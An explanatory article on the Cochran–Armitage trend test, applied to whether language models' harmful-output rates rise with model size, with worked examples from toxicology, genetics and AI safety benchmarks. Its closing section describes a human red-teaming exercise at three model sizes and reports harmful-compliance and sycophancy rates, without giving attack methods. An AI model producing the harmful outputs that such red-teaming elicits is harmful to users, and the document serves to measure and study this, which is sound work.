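# Testing in advance-specified order whether harmful outputs increase with model scale: the Cochran–Armitage trend test

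## The trend test and the question it answers

The Cochran–Armitage test for trend applies to data with ordered groups and two possible outcomes, such as yes and no. It tests whether the share of "yes" outcomes rises or falls across the groups in order. Drug researchers use it to check whether side effects become more frequent at higher doses, and geneticists use it to check whether a disease is more common among people with more copies of a gene variant. An AI developer that has trained a language model in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), can use it to check whether harmful outputs become more common as size grows.

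Each model size is one level of the test. A trial is one scored output, usually one response to one prompt. A judge, either a person or another model, classifies each output as harmful or not. The harm rate at each level is the share of outputs classified as harmful.

*SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, reports figures of this kind for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The unsafe rate was 6.2% for the model with 1 billion parameters (1B), 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. The paper calls this trend "largely monotonic". A monotonic rate never falls from one level to the next (or never rises), and this one falls once, between 12B and 27B. How easily chance alone could have produced the apparent rise depends on how many prompts each percentage is based on.

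### Why pairs and the ordinary chi-squared test serve badly

One approach is to compare the sizes two at a time. Four sizes make six pairs, and if the true harm rates are all equal, six separate tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive about a fifth of the time. Correcting for this makes each comparison less sensitive. Each comparison also uses data from only two sizes, and the results can differ in direction, as they would for Gemma 3 with a rise from 4B to 12B and a small fall from 12B to 27B.

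Two model sizes allow only a pairwise comparison. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared the larger Pro and smaller Flash versions of Google's Gemini models on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In generation 2.5, the larger model was more sycophantic, with a mean score of 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0, the larger models were slightly less sycophantic, at 1.46 against 1.53. Both differences were significant at p < 0.001. However small the p-value, comparing two sizes per generation can't separate an effect of size from other differences between the products.

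The other familiar tool is Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the count in each cell of a table with the count that equal rates would produce and adds up the squared gaps. It uses all the levels at once but not their order, so moving the 27B column between the 1B and 4B columns doesn't change the result. For this reason, Chuang-Stein and Agresti (1997), in *A Review of Tests for Detecting a Monotone Dose-Response Relationship*, call such tests inappropriate against an ordered alternative. They note that when a monotone trend exists, methods designed to detect it are more powerful.

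The American statistician William Cochran argued in *Some Methods for Strengthening the Common χ² Tests* (1954) that the ordinary test isn't designed to detect any particular pattern, so it often misses the one a researcher had good reason to expect. He recommended adding tests for specific patterns, including a steady rise or fall in a proportion. Peter Armitage, a British medical statistician, developed the test for that pattern a year later in *Tests for Linear Trends in Proportions and Frequencies*, and it is named after both men.

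### How the statistic works

The data go into a table with two rows and K columns, one column per level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | … | Level K | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | … | $x_K$ | $X$ |
| Not harmful | $n_1 - x_1$ | $n_2 - x_2$ | … | $n_K - x_K$ | $N - X$ |
| Trials | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | … | $n_K$ | $N$ |

The overall harm rate is $\bar p = X/N$. If every level had this same rate, level $i$ would produce about $n_i \bar p$ harmful outputs, so $x_i - n_i \bar p$ is the excess (or, when negative, the shortfall) at that level. The analyst gives each level a number $t_i$, its weight, which places it on a scale. Statisticians also call these numbers scores. The trend statistic multiplies each excess by its weight and adds the results:

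$$T = \sum_i t_i\,(x_i - n_i \bar p)$$

$T$ is large and positive when the excesses occur at the levels with high weights and the shortfalls at the levels with low weights. It is negative when harm decreases along the order. When the excesses and shortfalls are unrelated to the order, they mostly cancel, and $T$ is near zero.

Judging whether $T$ is large requires its typical size under chance. Write $\bar t = \sum n_i t_i / N$ for the average weight over all trials. A little algebra turns $T$ into $\sum (t_i - \bar t)\,x_i$, a weighted sum of the harmful counts. If the trials are independent and share one rate, the count at level $i$ has variance $n_i\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and the variances of independent counts add up:

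$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \bar p(1-\bar p)\sum_i n_i\,(t_i - \bar t)^2 \qquad\qquad Z = \frac{T}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)}}$$

The SAS documentation page *Cochran-Armitage Test for Trend* gives the statistic in this second form. If the true rates are equal and there is enough data, $Z$ follows the standard normal curve, so it is above 1.64 about 5% of the time, and either above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

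Only the relative spacing of the weights matters. Adding 7 to every weight changes nothing, because the excesses sum to zero and the gaps $t_i - \bar t$ don't change. Multiplying every weight by 10 makes both $T$ and its standard error ten times larger, so $Z$ stays the same. The weights 0, 1, 2 therefore give the same test as 1, 2, 3 or 10, 20, 30, while 1, 10, 100 gives a different one.

If a straight line is fitted to the harm rates, with the weights on the horizontal axis, $T$ is proportional to its slope, and the test checks whether that slope differs from zero. $T$ also comes from logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the logarithm of the odds of harm is $\alpha + \beta t_i$. The score test of $\beta = 0$ uses the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $\beta$ at zero, and this slope equals $T$ when $\alpha$ is set to its best-fitting value under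 equal rates. *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016) gives the equivalence for a model without further covariates. An analyst who later wants to adjust for the type of prompt can therefore move to a logistic regression and still test for the same trend.

*An efficient asymptotic approach for testing monotone proportions* (2014) points out that the squared statistic is the same whatever function links the weights to the rate, so the result does not require a logistic curve either.

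### A worked example

Take an invented family of three sizes. The developer runs 400 prompts on each, and the judge finds 12, 20 and 28 harmful outputs.

| | Small | Middle | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 12 | 20 | 28 | 60 |
| Trials | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Harm rate | 3% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Expected if rates are equal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Excess | −8 | 0 | +8 | 0 |

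With weights 0, 1 and 2, $T$ is $0 \times (-8) + 1 \times 0 + 2 \times 8 = 16$. The average weight is 1, so the variance is $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 400 \times (1 + 0 + 1) = 38$, and the standard error is its square root, 6.16. $Z$ is therefore 16/6.16, or 2.60, with a two-sided p-value of 0.009. The ordinary chi-squared test on the same table gives 6.74 on two degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.034.

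Neither comparison of adjacent sizes shows a significant difference: p = 0.15 for small against middle and 0.23 for middle against large. Small against large gives p = 0.009, the same as the trend test, because with three evenly spaced levels of equal size, the middle level has the average weight and drops out of $T$. But an analyst who ran all three comparisons has to correct for multiple testing, and a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, raises 0.009 to 0.028. With four or more levels, the inner levels also contribute to $T$, and no single pairwise comparison can match it.

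### Trend and departure from trend

The chi-squared value and $Z$ are closely related. Cochran showed that the total chi-squared splits into two parts:

$$X^2_{\text{total}} = Z^2 + X^2_{\text{departure}}$$

The total has $K-1$ degrees of freedom. $Z^2$ has one of them and measures how far the rates follow a straight line in the weights. The departure has the remaining $K-2$ and measures how far the rates stray from that line. The line is straight on the scale that the weights define. Stata's *nptrend* manual entry notes that with weights such as 1, 3, 10, 12, a "linear" trend may look quite bent when plotted by group number.

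The same three counts in different orders show the split at work.

| Harmful outputs (small, middle, large) | Total chi-squared | Trend part, Z² | Departure part | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 20, 28 | 6.74 | 6.74 | 0 | 2.60 |
| 20, 12, 28 | 6.74 | 1.68 | 5.05 | 1.30 |
| 28, 20, 12 | 6.74 | 6.74 | 0 | −2.60 |

In the first row, the rates of 3%, 5% and 7% lie exactly on a line, so the whole chi-square statistic of 6.74 is due to trend. The trend test gives p = 0.009 and the ordinary test gives p = 0.034 only because the trend test uses one degree of freedom and the ordinary test uses two. In the second row, the total is still 6.74, but most of it is due to departure from a linear trend.

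The trend test can lose its extra power when rates don't rise steadily, as in the fictional migraine trial in Stata's manual, where relief dips at the second dose. Four doses, each given to 200 patients, bring relief to 60%, 54%, 58.5% and 68.5%. The trend test with evenly spaced weights gives $Z$ = 1.94 and p = 0.053. The departure from the trend gives a chi-squared statistic of 5.45 on two degrees of freedom, with p = 0.066. Neither result is significant at the 5% level, but $Z^2$ and 5.45 sum to 9.21. That total is the ordinary chi-squared statistic on three degrees of freedom, which rejects equal rates with p = 0.027.

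The Gemma 3 rates fit a steady rise better. With evenly spaced weights and 50 prompts per size, they would give $Z$ = 1.60, which could fairly easily arise by chance. With 200 prompts per size, the same rates would give $Z$ = 3.20, and the chi-square for departure from the trend would be only 2.2 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.33), so the small fall at 27B would be no reason to doubt a steady rise.

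The normal curve is an approximation. An analyst can avoid it by shuffling the outcomes among the trials many thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled data show a trend at least as strong as the real one. For the migraine data, 100,000 shuffles gave p = 0.059, compared with 0.053 from the normal curve. The difference matters most when harmful outputs are rare.

### One direction or two

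A one-sided test for rising harm counts only large positive values of $Z$ as evidence. In the worked example, it gives p = 0.0047, half the two-sided value. A two-sided test counts large values in either direction, so it needs a higher threshold, 1.96 instead of 1.64.

The halved, one-sided p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the data. SAS prints the right-sided p-value when the statistic is positive and the left-sided one when it is zero or negative, so the one-sided p-value it reports always follows the direction of the data. An analyst who compares that value with 0.05, whichever direction that is, has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

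*A modified Armitage test for more than a linear trend on proportions* (2020) says that researchers usually know which direction a trend should run before they look for it. This is true of many drugs and poisons. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) used a one-sided version of a related rank-based test, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, because the researchers had built their score to fall as residual disease increases. Model size gives much weaker grounds for a one-sided test. A larger model may be better both at following a harmful instruction and at recognising that it should refuse, and the trends in the two Gemini generations ran in opposite directions.

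Choosing a one-sided or two-sided test can change the findings. Fang, Wang and Sha (2009), in *Armitage's trend test for genome-wide association analysis*, ran the test on 10,000 gene variants in 868 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 1,194 without. The two-sided version identified 13 variants. The one-sided version, which tested only whether the rarer form of the gene was associated with the disease, identified six of them, the same six that a larger combined sample supported. One of the seven it excluded had a two-sided p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Fang and colleagues had reasons from genetics to think those seven were false positives. But a one-sided test for rising harm would also miss a steep fall, so a developer who cares about both possibilities should use the two-sided version.

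### Why the analyst must fix the weights first

Any set of weights gives a valid test, provided that the analyst chose it without looking at the outcomes. Fang and colleagues repeat a point from Armitage's original paper: the weights affect the test's power and leave its validity alone. (How to choose good ones is a subject on which animal cancer studies have long experience.)

Choosing the weights based on the data is a problem. In the migraine example, evenly spaced weights gave p = 0.053. Replacing them with 1, 4, 9, 16, which fit a curve that steepens at higher doses, gave p = 0.021. Stata's manual questions using the command to search for the smallest p-value and recommends logistic regression for exploring the shape of a curve.

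$Z^2$ is largest when the weights are the observed harm rates themselves. The departure from trend is then zero, so $Z^2$ equals the whole chi-squared. An analyst who uses these weights is judging a quantity with $K-1$ degrees of freedom as if it had one. Requiring the weights to rise with model size reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a one-sided test on three levels with equal sample sizes, an analyst who tunes the spacing of rising weights to fit the data gets a false alarm about 9% of the time instead of 5%. If the analyst also picks the direction after seeing the data, the rate is nearly 19%.

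The test should therefore be prespecified, meaning that the analyst writes it down and dates it before seeing any outcome data, with one set of weights and one direction. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) shows how to report a test that misses this standard. It includes 17 trend tests of whether models reject flawed mechanical designs more often as the flaw's margin grows, using the logarithm of the margin as the weight and 5,000 shuffles for each p-value. The researchers added these tests after seeing earlier results, and the paper labels them exploratory and corrects the p-values for the number of tests. One model, Opus 4.8, rejected none of 10 flaws at margins of 1% or less and 5 of 8 at margins of 3–6%, with a corrected p-value of 0.084.

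An analyst who can't choose one set of weights can name several beforehand and correct for using them all. The 2020 paper on the modified Armitage test describes a version with three sets: the dose itself, its rank and its logarithm. This version takes the largest of the three resulting statistics and compares it with their joint distribution, which accounts for the strong correlation between them. Fang and colleagues also recommend trying multiple sets of weights and both directions to get more information from a genome scan. That is reasonable for a search that later studies will check, but using the same approach for a single confirmatory answer about one model family would require a similar correction.

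### What a rejection establishes

The null hypothesis is that the harm rate is the same at every level. Rejecting it supports only the conclusion that the rates differ and that, overall, they tend to increase with the weights.

A significant $Z$ does not establish that the rate rises at every step. *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates* warns that popular trend tests may not test for monotonicity at all, and *LatentMD* (2026) provides an example. This benchmark measures formatting failures in text that language models write, and it applies the Cochran–Armitage test across four levels of prompt complexity with evenly spaced weights. For the model Qwen3-7B, the failure rates were 53.7%, 13.2%, 47.0% and 52.6%. The first level has the highest rate, yet $Z$ is +3.20, with p = 0.001. In a caption, the paper interprets a positive $Z$ as a sign that the rate "increases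 monotonically", which these four rates contradict, though its text acknowledges non-monotone profiles in some models. If the 2,160 prompts per model divide evenly among the four levels, the total chi-squared for this row is about 245. The trend accounts for only about 10 of it, which leaves a departure statistic of about 235, large enough to show that the rates do not follow a linear trend.

The reverse error is to take a small $Z$ as evidence of equal rates. Qwen3-32B failed on 67.0%, 30.1%, 36.1% and 62.1% of prompts at the same four levels. Those rates differ widely, but they form a U, so the high rates at the two ends nearly cancel in the statistic and $Z$ is only −0.95.

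Rejecting the null hypothesis also doesn't identify the cause of a trend. In the clinical trials that Chuang-Stein and Agresti discuss, researchers randomly assign patients to doses, so a trend across doses is hard to attribute to anything but dose. Model size isn't randomly assigned. The models in a family may also differ in training data or in how much safety training they received, and a trend in harm rates would reflect those differences as well as size. Nor does the p-value measure how large the increase is. With enough prompts, even an increase from 3.0% to 3.3% will be significant.

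### Use on language models so far, and two assumptions

Researchers have only recently begun to apply the test to language models, mostly to compare levels of something other than model size. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) used it on harmful outputs across three doses of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) used it on false alarms across five successive configurations of Anthropic's Claude. Studies of model size have generally used other methods. For example, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) computed rank correlations between violation rates and the logarithm of model size, then fitted regressions with a separate baseline for each model family. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) preregistered a study across sizes of the Qwen family, but it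 fits scaling exponents and does not test for a trend in harm rates. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have prespecified the Cochran–Armitage test for harmful outputs across the sizes of one model family.

The closest match is an experiment on training time. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained copies of a 3B Llama model to prefer harmful responses, for between 50 and 2,000 steps, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. Paul preregistered the ordered hypothesis that harmful compliance rises monotonically with the number of steps, but tested it with Spearman's rank correlation over six step levels, which came to 0.986. Six rates in perfect order give that value when two of them tie, and Paul reports a plateau between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

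Spearman's correlation treats Paul's experiment as six observations. The Cochran–Armitage test would treat it as 1,980, one for each instruction at each level, and would be far more sensitive. That sensitivity depends on the assumption that trials are independent and have the same harm rate within each level. When trials resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering, they carry less information than the variance formula assumes. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) put each of 199 harmful prompts to models in English and five Indic languages, and notes that responses to versions of the same prompt are correlated, so treating them as independent would understate the standard errors. In the worked example, suppose the 400 trials at each size were 100 prompts asked four times each, and all four answers to a prompt got the same verdict. The true standard error would be twice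 what the formula gives, and $Z$ would drop from 2.60 to 1.30. The formula also omits between-run variation, the differences in harm rate among models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds. With one model per size, such a difference can be mistaken for an effect of size.

The test also assumes that the levels have a real order that doesn't depend on the outcomes. Parameter counts within a single model family meet this condition fairly well. It is less clear whether successive product releases do, since they differ in many ways at once, or whether a list of models from several companies sorted by size does. The formula returns a $Z$ for such a list with any weights, even if the order is meaningless.

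## How animal cancer studies fix the weights in advance

Toxicologists have long used the trend test to check whether a chemical causes cancer in rats and mice. The weights are usually the doses, which researchers must choose before they expose any animals.

### The standard study

Federal agencies use the US National Toxicology Program's (NTP) studies of chemicals when they write regulations. *A Survival-Adjusted Quantal-Response Test for Analysis of Tumor Incidence Rates* (Peddada and Kissling, 2005) describes the standard design. Researchers randomly assign male and female rats and mice to a control group or to a low, medium or high dose, typically with 50 animals per group. The study lasts two years. Pathologists examine each animal for tumours after it dies, and analysts run a trend test for each type of tumour. Each animal is one trial, and a tumour of that type counts as "yes".

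Drug companies submit similar studies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's 2001 draft *Guidance for Industry* recommends exposing animals to the highest doses they can tolerate, so that a small number of them can reveal risks that would be much smaller at human doses. Its formula for the trend statistic uses the dose itself as the weight. Without this convention, an analyst could fix the doses in advance and still switch the weights to ranks or logarithms after counting the tumours.

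One of the FDA's worked examples concerns liver tumours in male mice. The tumours appeared in 7 of 100 control animals, 8 of 50 at a daily dose of 10 mg per kilogram, 8 of 50 at 20 mg and 12 of 50 at 40 mg. Using the doses as weights gives $Z$ = 2.80, and evenly spaced weights give almost the same value, 2.81.

### Animals that die early

A toxic dose can kill animals before they are old enough to develop tumours, so the raw share of animals with tumours can overstate or understate the dose's effect on tumours. The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical studies, each with 100 control animals and 100 treated ones.

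In the first study, the drug is toxic but doesn't cause cancer. In both groups, 30% of the animals that die at 15 months have tumours, as do 80% of those that die at 18 months. But 60 treated animals die at 15 months, compared with 20 controls. Overall, 50% of treated animals and 70% of controls have tumours, so the drug appears to protect against cancer, with p = 0.002. Comparing only animals that die at the same age gives p = 0.5. In the second study, the drug does cause tumours, but early deaths hide the effect, and the overall rate is 25% in both groups. The comparison by age gives p = 0.003.

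The National Toxicology Program (NTP) corrects for early deaths with the poly-3 test, a version of the Cochran–Armitage test described in its *Trend Test for Binary Data with Survivability and Clustering Adjustments* (2023). An animal counts as one full trial if it develops the tumour or survives to the end of the study. An animal that dies early without the tumour counts as the cube of the fraction of the study it lived through, so death at the halfway point counts as one eighth of a trial. The cube reflects the observation that tumour incidence rises roughly with the third power of age. The adjusted total for each dose group replaces its number of animals in the trend test, and the variance formula changes to match.

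The FDA recommends a version of this test when the cause of each animal's death isn't reliably known. When the cause is reliably known, FDA reviewers can divide the study into time intervals, compare observed with expected tumours in each, and add up the differences. For the liver tumours, this raises $Z$ from 2.80 to 2.88.

Tests of language models can lose trials in a similar way. A small model may answer many harmful requests with garbled text that could not help anyone. If the judge counts this text as safe, harm may appear to increase with size only because larger models write more coherently.

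### Significance thresholds

The NTP's statistical output uses the usual 5% level. For example, *Statistical Analysis of Non-Neoplastic Lesions* (2014), from NIEHS, the institute that houses the programme, lists results as significant when p is 0.05 or less.

The FDA uses stricter thresholds because a standard submission involves so many tests. It covers two species, two sexes and 30 or more tissues, so a harmless drug would probably produce some p-values below 0.05. The guidance therefore requires p below 0.005 ($Z$ above 2.58) for a trend in a common tumour and p below 0.025 ($Z$ above 1.96) for a rare one, defined as having a background rate of 1% or less. These thresholds keep the chance of at least one false positive in the whole submission at around 10%. The liver tumours, with $Z$ = 2.88 and p = 0.002, meet the stricter threshold of 0.005.

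For comparisons between the control group and the high dose, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.05. FDA statisticians once applied these to trend tests as well, but found that the overall false-positive rate was about twice as high as for the pairwise comparisons. The FDA has not made any of these rules binding and still labels the guidance, *Statistical Aspects of the Design, Analysis, and Interpretation of Chronic Rodent Carcinogenicity* (2001), a draft on its web page.

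A developer that tests one model family for ten kinds of harm would need a similar correction.

### What random assignment provides

Random assignment makes the assumptions of the trend test credible. If a chemical has no effect, each animal would have developed the same tumours at any dose, so only chance determines how many of the animals with tumours are in each group. The p-value is how often random assignment alone would produce a trend at least as strong as the observed one. Animals differ in genes and health, but random assignment stops these differences from systematically favouring one dose.

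Nobody assigns a language model its size at random. The closest equivalent would be to plan many training runs, randomly choose a size for each and keep everything else the same, which would be extremely expensive at the largest sizes.

Animal studies can also violate the assumption of independent trials. Some newer National Toxicology Program (NTP) studies begin exposure before birth and include two or three siblings of the same sex from each litter, all at the same dose. Siblings tend to resemble each other, so their results are clustered. The NTP simulated studies of a common tumour with a strong correlation between siblings (0.48) and no real effect. At the 5% level, the ordinary poly-3 test gave false positives in 7.6% of studies with two siblings per litter and 12.9% with five.

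The programme's corrected test estimates the variance from the differences between litters. In real data on lung haemorrhage in female rats, this raised the p-value from 0.014 to 0.042. A developer with only one model per size can't correct for variation between runs in the same way, because its data are like a study in which all the animals at a given dose came from one litter.

### How the spacing of doses affects power

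The doses in the liver study were fairly close together, but those in an NTP study of isoprene, a chemical that plants produce, were much more widely spaced. Female rats inhaled air with 0, 220, 700 or 7,000 parts per million, and 19, 35, 32 and 32 of the 50 rats in each group developed a type of mammary tumour. Each dosed group differed from the control group with p below 0.002, yet the NTP's trend test gave p = 0.105.

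The weights explain the discrepancy. On a scale where the control is 0 and the highest dose is 1, the middle doses are at 0.03 and 0.1. Nearly all of the increase in tumours occurs between 0 and 0.03, and the test is looking for a steady rise across the whole scale. Without the adjustment for early deaths, these counts give $Z$ = 1.01 with the doses as weights and 2.31 with evenly spaced weights. (Logarithms are not directly available, because zero has no logarithm.)

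Peddada and Kissling proposed a test that handles such patterns better. It uses the larger of two statistics, both of which adjust for early deaths. One is the NTP's trend statistic. The other measures the largest difference that remains after isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring rates wherever they fall until the sequence never decreases. The p-value comes from simulating the larger statistic when all the true rates are equal. For isoprene, the test gave p = 0.0014.

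They then compared the two tests on simulated studies with 50 animals per group. One set of studies used 2-fold spacing, with doses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the other used 5-fold spacing, with doses of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.5. For each spacing they tried 375 patterns with a real effect and 75 without one, and simulated each pattern 10,000 times.

| | 2-fold spacing | 5-fold spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns where power differed significantly | 270 of 375 | 264 of 375 |
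| Share of these where the combined test was more powerful | about 70% | almost 85% |
| Power at the combined test's largest advantage | 69% against 41.5% | 67.1% against 21.1% |
| Power at the NTP test's largest advantage | 50.2% against 45.4% | 33.1% against 29.3% |

The NTP test had more power when tumour rates rose in a straight line with dose, but always by less than five percentage points. The combined test's advantage reached 27.5 points with 2-fold spacing and 46 points with 5-fold spacing. Its highest false-positive rate was also lower, at 8.7% compared with 9.9% for the NTP test, though both were well above the nominal 5% level.

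### Three weightings of model size

The sizes of language models can be much further apart than these doses. Take a family with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 500 times the size of the smallest, and the last step alone is a 26-fold increase. There are at least three reasonable ways to turn these sizes into weights:

- Rank weights treat every step as equal.
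- Log-parameter weights treat every doubling as equal.
- Raw-parameter weights treat every added parameter as equal.

Chuang-Stein and Agresti write that analysts would normally use either the dose or its logarithm as weights, and that equally spaced weights are often a reasonable compromise when the categories have no obvious numeric values.

Suppose the developer runs 500 trials at each size and the judge finds 20, 30, 40 and 32 harmful outputs. The harm rate rises from 4% to 6% to 8%, then falls to 6.4%. The table puts each set of weights on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives the one-sided p-value for rising harm.

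| Weights | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B | Z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.027 |
| Log-parameter | 0 | 0.21 | 0.475 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.070 |
| Raw-parameter | 0 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Of the three sets of weights, only rank weights make the rise significant at the one-sided 5% level, where the threshold is 1.64. In a two-sided test, the rise isn't significant with any of them.

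Raw-parameter weights give such a small $Z$ because they place the three smaller models almost at the same point. The test then mainly compares the largest model's harm rate, 6.4%, with the other three models' combined rate, 6.0%. Log-parameter weights separate the smaller models but put more than half of the scale between 6.7B and 175B, where the harm rate falls. Rank weights put only a third of the scale there.

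All three tests are still valid if the developer chose the weights beforehand. When the true rates are equal, any fixed weighted sum of the excesses averages zero over repeated experiments, and the variance formula accounts for the weights, so the choice of weights affects only the power.

With equal numbers of trials and small differences between rates, the expected $Z$ is roughly the highest that any weights could achieve, multiplied by the correlation between the chosen weights and the true rates. If the true rate of harmful outputs rises by the same amount at each step, rank weights have a correlation of 1, log-parameter weights 0.98 and raw-parameter weights 0.79. A developer using raw-parameter weights would then need about 1.6 times as many trials to have the same chance of detecting the rise as with rank weights.

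Log-parameter weights are probably the best default for model sizes. They correlate fairly closely with both alternatives, at 0.91 with raw-parameter weights and 0.98 with ranks. They also don't depend on which other sizes the developer tests. Adding a 2.7B model to this family would move the 1.3B model from 0.33 to 0.25 on the rank scale and the 6.7B model from 0.67 to 0.75, but would not change the log-parameter weights of the original four.

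Chuang-Stein and Agresti advise analysts who are unsure to try two or three sensible sets of weights and check that the conclusions agree. In this example the conclusions differ, and a developer should report that but still base the result on the prespecified weights.

### Tests for an unknown shape

A developer may have no good reason to expect one pattern over another. Hothorn, Vaeth and Hothorn (2009), in *Trend tests for the evaluation of exposure-response relationships in epidemiological exposure studies*, point out that no trend test is the most powerful for every pattern. The usual remedy is to calculate several trend statistics and compare the largest with a higher threshold than a single test would require.

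Geneticists face a simple version of this problem, with three levels for zero, one or two copies of a gene variant. If the outer weights are 0 and 1, the middle weight should be 0 when only two copies raise the risk of disease (a recessive variant), 1 when one copy has the full effect (a dominant variant), and ½ when each copy adds the same amount. Geneticists usually don't know which of the three cases applies.

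In *Robust ranks of true associations in genome-wide case-control association studies*, Zheng, Joo and colleagues (2007) simulated 100,000 variants, nine of which affected the disease, and ranked them by strength of evidence. One was a recessive variant that raised the risk 2.5-fold in people with two copies. Its average rank was 1.5 with the recessive weights but 19,531 with the dominant ones. Ranking by the smallest of the three p-values, or equivalently the largest absolute $Z$, gave it an average rank of 4.2, slightly worse than with the right weights but far better than with the wrong ones.

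The same method works for the three weightings of model size, if the developer named them all beforehand. The one-sided threshold rises only from 1.64 to about 1.86, whereas a Bonferroni correction for three tests would raise it to 2.13. The largest $Z$ in the example, 1.92, is still significant, with a corrected p-value of about 0.043.

Hothorn and colleagues recommend looking for a change point, where the rate jumps from one constant value to another. Four sizes have three possible change points. For each one, the analyst compares the pooled rate below it with the pooled rate above it, then takes the largest of the three statistics. Each comparison is a contrast, meaning a weighted sum of the rates with weights that add up to zero, so the procedure is a multiple-contrast test. Other versions use more contrasts, including one that uses seven for four groups to cover every pattern of flat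 and rising steps.

In the example, the three comparisons give $Z$ = 2.27 for the smallest model against the other three, 2.06 for the smaller two against the larger two, and 0.32 for the largest against the rest. The corrected threshold is about 2.06, and the p-value for the largest statistic is about 0.03. The result also suggests that harm increases between 350M and 1.3B, though this location is less certain than the fact that there is a difference. In simulations with six groups, Hothorn and colleagues found that the method identified the correct change point 97% of the time when only the last group was higher, but 71% of the time when every group after the first was higher.

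These methods lose some power compared with a test that happens to use the right weights. The table below gives approximate power for the four model sizes in a one-sided test at the 5% level. In each row, the developer has just enough trials for the ideal weights to reach 80% power.

| True pattern | Rank weights | Log-parameter weights | Raw-parameter weights | Maximum of the three | Change-point test |
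|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rise at every step | 80% | 78% | 63% | 77% | 74% |
| Single jump from 350M to 1.3B | 61% | 49% | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Single jump from 6.7B to 175B | 61% | 72% | 80% | 77% | 70% |

The maximum test loses about three percentage points of power in the first and third rows, where one of its three weightings fits well. None of them fits an early jump, so in the second row it has less power than rank weights alone. The change-point test loses six points when the rise is steady and ten when there is a single jump at either end, but its power never drops below 70% in these cases. The change-point test is the safer choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid missing an increase of unknown shape.

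Toxicologists have adopted similar methods. Schaarschmidt, Sill and Hothorn (2008), in *Poly-k-Trend Tests for Survival Adjusted Analysis of Tumor Rates*, adapted multiple-contrast tests to tumour rates adjusted for early deaths. In its guidance, the FDA accepts a simpler alternative, comparisons with the control group, which may be more appropriate than a trend test when, for example, a low dose already saturates the drug's receptor.

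How the developer divides the trials among the model sizes can matter even more than the choice of test. Hothorn and colleagues considered four groups with a true rate of 5% in the first three and 10% in the last. The change-point test had 68% power with 200 trials in each group, but only 25% when the same 800 trials were split into 540, 200, 40 and 20. Increasing the first group from 540 to 9,740 trials left the power at 25%. A developer that runs only a few prompts on its largest model to save money therefore can't make up for the lost power by running thousands more on the smallest.

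## Human red teaming at three model sizes

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early and unusually large exercise at the AI company Anthropic. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 paid workers in the US made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the data are public and pose most of the problems that a trend test on human attacks must handle.

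Each attack was one conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Workers completed the conversations in sets of five.

At each size, workers attacked four versions of the model:

- The plain model had one example conversation to show it how to act as an assistant.
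- The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 responses, and a second model, called a preference model, chose the two least harmful to show the worker.
- The RLHF model (reinforcement learning from human feedback) started as the prompted model, and further training pushed it towards responses that the preference model scored highly.

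| Attacks | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 | 7,138 |
| 13B | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 | 8,316 |
| 52B | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 | 23,507 |

The cell for the 52B prompted model is much larger than the rest because Ganguli and colleagues used the attacks on that model to train the preference model. Pooling the four versions could therefore create a false trend, so each version needs its own trend test. Suppose that, at every size, attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the plain and prompted models, 25% against RLHF and 10% against rejection sampling. Size would have no effect, but the pooled success rates would rise with size from 28.7% to 31.3% to 36.4%, with a $Z$ of about 13, because three quarters of the 52B attacks were on the easily attacked prompted model.

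The choice of weights matters less here than in the isoprene study. Model size grows four- to five-fold at each step, from 2.7B to 13B to 52B parameters, so log-parameter weights (0, 0.53, 1) almost match rank weights.

### Two outcomes, two answers

Ganguli and colleagues measured harm in two main ways. One was the workers' own ratings, which showed no clear trend with model size for any version. They had expected a trend because larger models had usually produced more toxic text in their earlier work.

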